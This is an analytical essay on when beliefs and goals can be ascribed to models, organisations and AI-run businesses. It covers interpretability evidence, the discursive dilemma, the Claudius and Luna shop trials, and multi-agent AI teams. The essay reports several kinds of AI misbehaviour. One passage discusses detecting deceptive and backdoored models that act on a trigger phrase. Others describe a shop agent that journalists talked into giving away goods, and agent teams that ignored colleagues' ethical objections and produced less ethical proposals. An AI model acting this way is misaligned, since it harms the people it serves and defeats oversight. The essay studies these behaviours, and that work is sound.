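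The inner evidence settled the choice between two ascriptions that predicted the same finished poem. But the activity looked like a plan only because changing it changed the line as changing a plan would. Friedman and Duede discuss the philosopher Williams's view that such representations have some but not all of the features of an intention. For example, an intention should also be fairly stable and fit with the agent's other intentions, and activity that lasts for one line of verse is weak evidence of either.

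When two goals fit all the behaviour researchers have seen, they could sometimes choose between the two by changing what happens inside the system. In CoinRun, they could look for the activations that represent the coin and suppress them. If the network still ran to the right, they would have reason to expect it to run past a coin in a new place, even if they had no way to move the coin.

Brown and Jones's disagreement about Ella may be different. If their interpretations did equally well after every possible intervention on her brain, Dennett and Fodor would still disagree about whether there was a fact left to discover. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because by assumption every experiment has already been done. But most real ties last only because nobody has yet tried a situation or intervention in which the two interpretations make different predictions.

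Evidence from inside a model would be most useful for detecting deception, because a capable model that was hiding its goals would behave like an honest one. But the shortage of clear examples of deception that Smith and colleagues describe also affects detectors that read activations. One candidate is a model that other researchers trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Later work suggests that this behavior may be a conditioned reflex rather than planned deception, so a detector that worked on this model might fail on one that was planning to deceive.

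## Do companies and AI-run institutions have beliefs and goals in this sense?

Organisations are easier to look inside than brains or language models, since an investigator can read the emails and question the staff, but people who deal with companies seldom do. Suppose a rival is about to open a shop across the road from a branch of a supermarket chain with 50,000 employees. A supplier who thinks the chain wants market share will expect it to cut prices in that town. To predict this from facts about individual staff, the supplier would need to know who sets the prices, what she has heard about the rival and whose approval she needs. If she resigned, her successor would probably cut prices too, just as a stockbroker can order the same shares with different finger movements.

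The rule "it matches its rivals' prices" predicts the price cut equally well without mentioning a goal. But the goal of market share also predicts longer opening hours, local advertising and perhaps an offer to buy the rival. Different departments would do these things for different immediate reasons, so no rule about prices covers them all. The goal doesn't predict who will sign the order, or that it will come three weeks late because two departments are arguing over which should pay.

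An organisation that we can predict in this way is a group agent. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that group agents are real. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List says that if we can't explain what these organisations do without ascribing goals to them, we have a provisional reason to believe that they have goals, just as we believe in gravity because physical explanations require it. He excludes the pedestrians in a street, because treating them as one agent doesn't help explain their movements. He also excludes strikers, who act together but remain separate agents.

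Social scientists' models show that ascribing goals to firms is convenient, but a sceptic will ask whether an account of the firms' members would have predicted the same things.

### Three directors and a factory

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that "the board wants a factory" can't always be short for "most of the directors want a factory". Three directors might agree that the company should build a factory if demand will be high and the company can borrow cheaply, but not otherwise.

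| Director | Will demand be high? | Can we borrow cheaply? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the factory, even though meeting both conditions means building it. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit discusses a similar case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges have to order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges vote for a retrial.

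In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit describes two ways for a group to decide. The directors can vote on the conditions and accept the conclusion that follows, so they build the factory although two of them oppose it. Or they can vote on the factory itself and not build it, but then the board must reject a condition that two of them accept. Either way, a consistent board overrules a majority of its members on something.

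Changing the voting rule won't help if the new rule treats all directors and all questions alike. The board's answer to a question then depends only on how many directors say yes to it. "Should we build?" and "Should we not build?" must get opposite answers. One director says yes to the first and two say yes to the second, so exactly one of those totals must be enough to carry a question. If two votes are enough and one isn't, the board gives the inconsistent answers in the bottom row of the table. If one vote is enough and two aren't, the board's answers are still inconsistent, because it decides to build with one vote in favor while denying both conditions, which have two votes each.

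List cites general results of this kind, which show that a group's view on a question can't always depend only on what its members think about that question, even though their views on all the questions together determine it. The board has to give some questions priority or give some directors more say.

A group may even hold a view that none of its members shares. Suppose the factory also needs planning permission, and each director thinks a different one of the three conditions will fail. Each condition still gets two of the three votes, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will build a factory that all its directors oppose.

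Such conflicts needn't be rare. If each of three directors independently picks one of the four consistent sets of answers at random, the pattern in the table arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 percent. With a very large board, the chance rises to about 25 percent. Real directors talk to one another before they vote, so the true figure could be quite different.

The dilemma matters for prediction because a board rarely settles everything at one meeting. Suppose it agrees in January that demand will be high and in March that it can borrow cheaply, and its bank and suppliers act on both statements. In June, an outsider who has read the minutes and expects the board to be consistent will predict that it will build the factory, while one who has only asked each director about the factory will predict that it won't. If the board stands by its record, treating the board as having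 beliefs gives the better prediction.

### Organizations as true believers

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen also argues that groups can be agents, but without relying on a voting paradox. The title of her article *Organizations as true believers* (2002) recalls Dennett's Oxford lecture. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. She rejects both the view that talk of their beliefs is only metaphorical and attempts to reduce those beliefs to the members' own.

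Tollefsen's reason is interpretationism, the view that organisations are agents if we can interpret them as agents. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she adds that an agent needs a "rational point of view" from which it deliberates and has authority and responsibility, and she argues that organisations have one. For example, if a company's stated reason for closing a plant contradicts its annual report, a journalist can point this out and expect the company to explain the contradiction or correct the report. Nobody could expect this of the pedestrians in a street as a group. Tollefsen's condition therefore partly captures the standards that Haugeland thought anyone recognising beliefs must apply.

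List treats the successful interpretation of a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one, but not as enough to make it one. In his view, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company's sales forecasts could be states of the first kind, and its sales targets states of the second.

The two views give different answers if nothing in the supermarket chain represents market share. Perhaps the chain copies what it did last year, and competition has bankrupted all the chains whose habits lost them customers. Tollefsen could still say that the chain wants market share if this predicts its behaviour well enough, but List would have to say that the evidence had misled us.

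### Could we predict the members instead?

A critic can accept everything about the three directors and see no need to treat the board as a fourth agent, because anyone who knows the directors' opinions and the voting procedure can work out what the board will do. List and Pettit don't deny that the board depends on its members in this way, and List writes in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Moen (2023) challenges their realism in *Groups as fictional agents*, arguing that group agency is a fiction.

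Tactical voting makes the objection stronger. Baker doesn't want the factory, so if the board votes on the conditions, he may say that demand will be low although he expects it to be high. The minutes will then contain a forecast that two of the three directors disbelieve. An observer who takes this forecast for the company's belief will expect the company to cut production at its other factories. If the managers know the vote was tactical and ignore the forecast, the observer would have predicted better from Baker's motives. If they cut production, the forecast is working as the company's belief, however it got into the minutes.

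If a company has a board of three, asking the directors is easy and often tells an observer more than treating the company as a single agent. Nobody can ask all the employees of a company with 50,000, and much of what they would say has no bearing on prices. An account of the individuals is in principle more accurate than an account of the company, just as physics is more accurate than the design stance, but it also takes much more work to complete.

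At least one study has tried to test the argument on real decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compares reasons in a court's opinions that most of the judges supported with premises that the court stated although only a minority supported them. If both had equal force as precedents, that would have suggested that the court had a mind of its own. The study found that the group's views did not diverge from those of its members. This weakens the discursive dilemma as a proof of group minds, but precedents are a special case, and the result doesn't show how well goals predict what firms do.

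The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes another sceptical view, that a sentence such as "The Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" is useful but strictly false. Opponents reply that suing tobacco companies seems to presuppose that companies really have intentions. That proves little by itself, because there can be good practical reasons to allow such lawsuits even if companies' intentions are fictional.

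### Conflicting aims and missing names

Organisations also pursue aims that conflict. The supermarket chain's sales staff may want to sell more at any price, while its accountants want a higher profit on each item. List answers that disagreement among members doesn't matter as long as we still need the group's goals to explain what it does overall. This holds for the chain if one department usually wins or the departments settle on a stable compromise. If the winner changes from week to week, an observer will predict the chain better by ascribing a goal to each department and finding out which one is winning.

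Sometimes no goal at any level helps predict what an organisation will do. List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The company presumably wanted its ships to arrive, and nobody could have predicted the sinking from that goal. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, and an inspector who had studied them beforehand could have predicted that something would go wrong. The inspector would have been using the design stance on an organisation that had stopped working properly.

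Talk of corporate goals, such as "The company put profit before safety", can also hide who made a decision. After the ferry sank, no individual bore as much legal responsibility as seemed fitting. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, would hold both the company and the individuals responsible. People can be responsible for carrying out a group's action, for authorising it or for designing the organisation that produced it. In the case of the factory that no director wanted, the person who chose the voting procedure bears some responsibility. We need to know who played these roles to assign blame, even though we can predict what a company will do without knowing.

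### An AI shopkeeper

List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Group agents and AI systems both have to combine information from several sources into reasonably consistent beliefs. He stresses that a company consists of people, while people only design and operate an AI system. In the last two years, researchers have begun to let AI agents run whole businesses.

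In 2025, Anthropic and the safety firm Andon Labs let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, a version of Claude named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits from it". The table compares what Claudius did, as reported by Anthropic, with what an observer would have expected under each of two goals.

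| What Claudius did | Would "it wants profit" predict this? | Would "it wants to please customers" predict this? |
|---|---|---|
| Found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted | Yes | Yes |
| Offered a discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all its customers | No | Yes |
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | No | Yes |
| Passed up $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online | No | No |
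| Promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer | No | No |

An observer could still attribute the goal of profit to Claudius and explain the metal cubes by a false belief, since it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. A false belief explains the discounts less well. When an employee pointed out how few customers would pay the full price, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

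The goal of pleasing customers therefore fits better, though anyone can find a goal that fits after reading the record. In a second phase of the trial, that goal could be tested against new behavior. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what its stock had cost. It also had a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled out profit margins below 50 percent.

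Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price. An agent that can't use one means to its goal can be expected to try another, so a goal of pleasing customers predicts the extra refunds, while a habit of handing out discount codes doesn't.

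This is only weak evidence for the goal. Anthropic changed several things at once, and refunds may also have risen because the shop was selling more. The shop did start to make money, possibly in spite of Cash. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, and says they made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The agent had the same weakness with less friendly customers. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that it was quickly manipulated at *The Wall Street Journal*, where its task again included making a profit. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

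In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, all of which we would predict from that goal. It also muddled the work schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, as in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). A human manager who wants a profit can also buy too many candles, so these mistakes are better evidence of limited skill than of some other goal.

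Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. This resembles List's recommendation that a person or company should accept liability for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, unless the systems can act as moral agents. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that such agreements work only where we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

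### A consultancy staffed by one model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent doing the same job, which these trials didn't do. It used twelve tasks that set business success against ethics. Ten asked for a consultant's proposal, for example on how a regional bank could increase its profits. Each of these drew on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company, so an unlawful solution was known to exist. The other two tasks asked for software, including a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

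When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. People rated 74 of the proposals on ethics without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On average, they gave the teams 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more tasks, but refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the difference in the automatic scores.

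An observer could therefore predict the teams fairly well from the business goal alone, but would also need the goal of staying within the principles to predict the single agents. Every team member was the same model as the single agent, and the transcripts suggest that the difference came from the division of labour. An agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns by email, their teammates ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. As with the board of directors, the group reached a result that its members tended to reject when they considered the whole question.

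The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher single agents scored than teams on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly vanished in two of the three settings and didn't change in the third. Shen and colleagues found no clear overall gap for two models from OpenAI. So the experiment shows that a team can pursue a different goal from its members, but it doesn't show that AI organisations generally do.

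### What changes when the staff are copies?

Copies of one model could make an organisation easier to predict. If all three directors gave the same answer to every question, the discursive dilemma couldn't arise, because each director would share all the majority's views. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. When an engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

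If two people each independently miss one problem in five, both will miss a given problem one time in 25. Two copies of an AI that miss the same problems will both miss one in five, so the second copy catches nothing the first missed. Anthropic observed shared blind spots in its two agents, and it extrapolated from cases like this when it warned that many similar agents across an economy could fail together.

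Agents running on the same model don't always share a purpose, as Shen and colleagues' teams show, and interactions between copies don't always serve a purpose that anyone can state. Claudius and Cash sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", which we couldn't have predicted by assuming that they wanted to make a profit or please customers. The design stance does better here, because Anthropic had already described a similar drift towards spiritual themes in an earlier model, and stricter instructions eventually stopped it. Large groups of agents can still share a goal, as most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done.

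### Institutions that need people less

Going from an office fridge to a government is a big step, supported so far mainly by argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that institutions need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. They argue that this need has done at least as much as voting to make institutions serve human interests. If AI systems did most of the work, and taxes on AI profits funded the state, the need would shrink. Competition would then favour the firms and states that relied on people least. Institutions could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

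The drift would be hard to notice because different goals can predict the same conduct for a long time. A state that wants to serve its citizens will pay for schools, and so will one that wants only revenue and a strong army, as long as it needs educated workers and soldiers. As with the coin in CoinRun, an observer can't tell these goals apart until circumstances change.

Rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This is evidence that a state's need for its people affects how it treats them, but rentier states differ from others in many other ways, and they still need human officials and soldiers.

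Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and demand changes, perhaps before AI has spread very far, and he thinks the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the drift. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies that gain from automation to spend some of their profits on influencing politics and culture. They add that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people come to depend on the state even though it no longer needs them.

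Neither side has measured how strong these opposing pressures are. Jedlička offers his examples from the history of technology mainly as analogies, and they show that people have some choice about how they use an invention. But in the past, workers and soldiers could refuse to do things that nobody else could do, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power.
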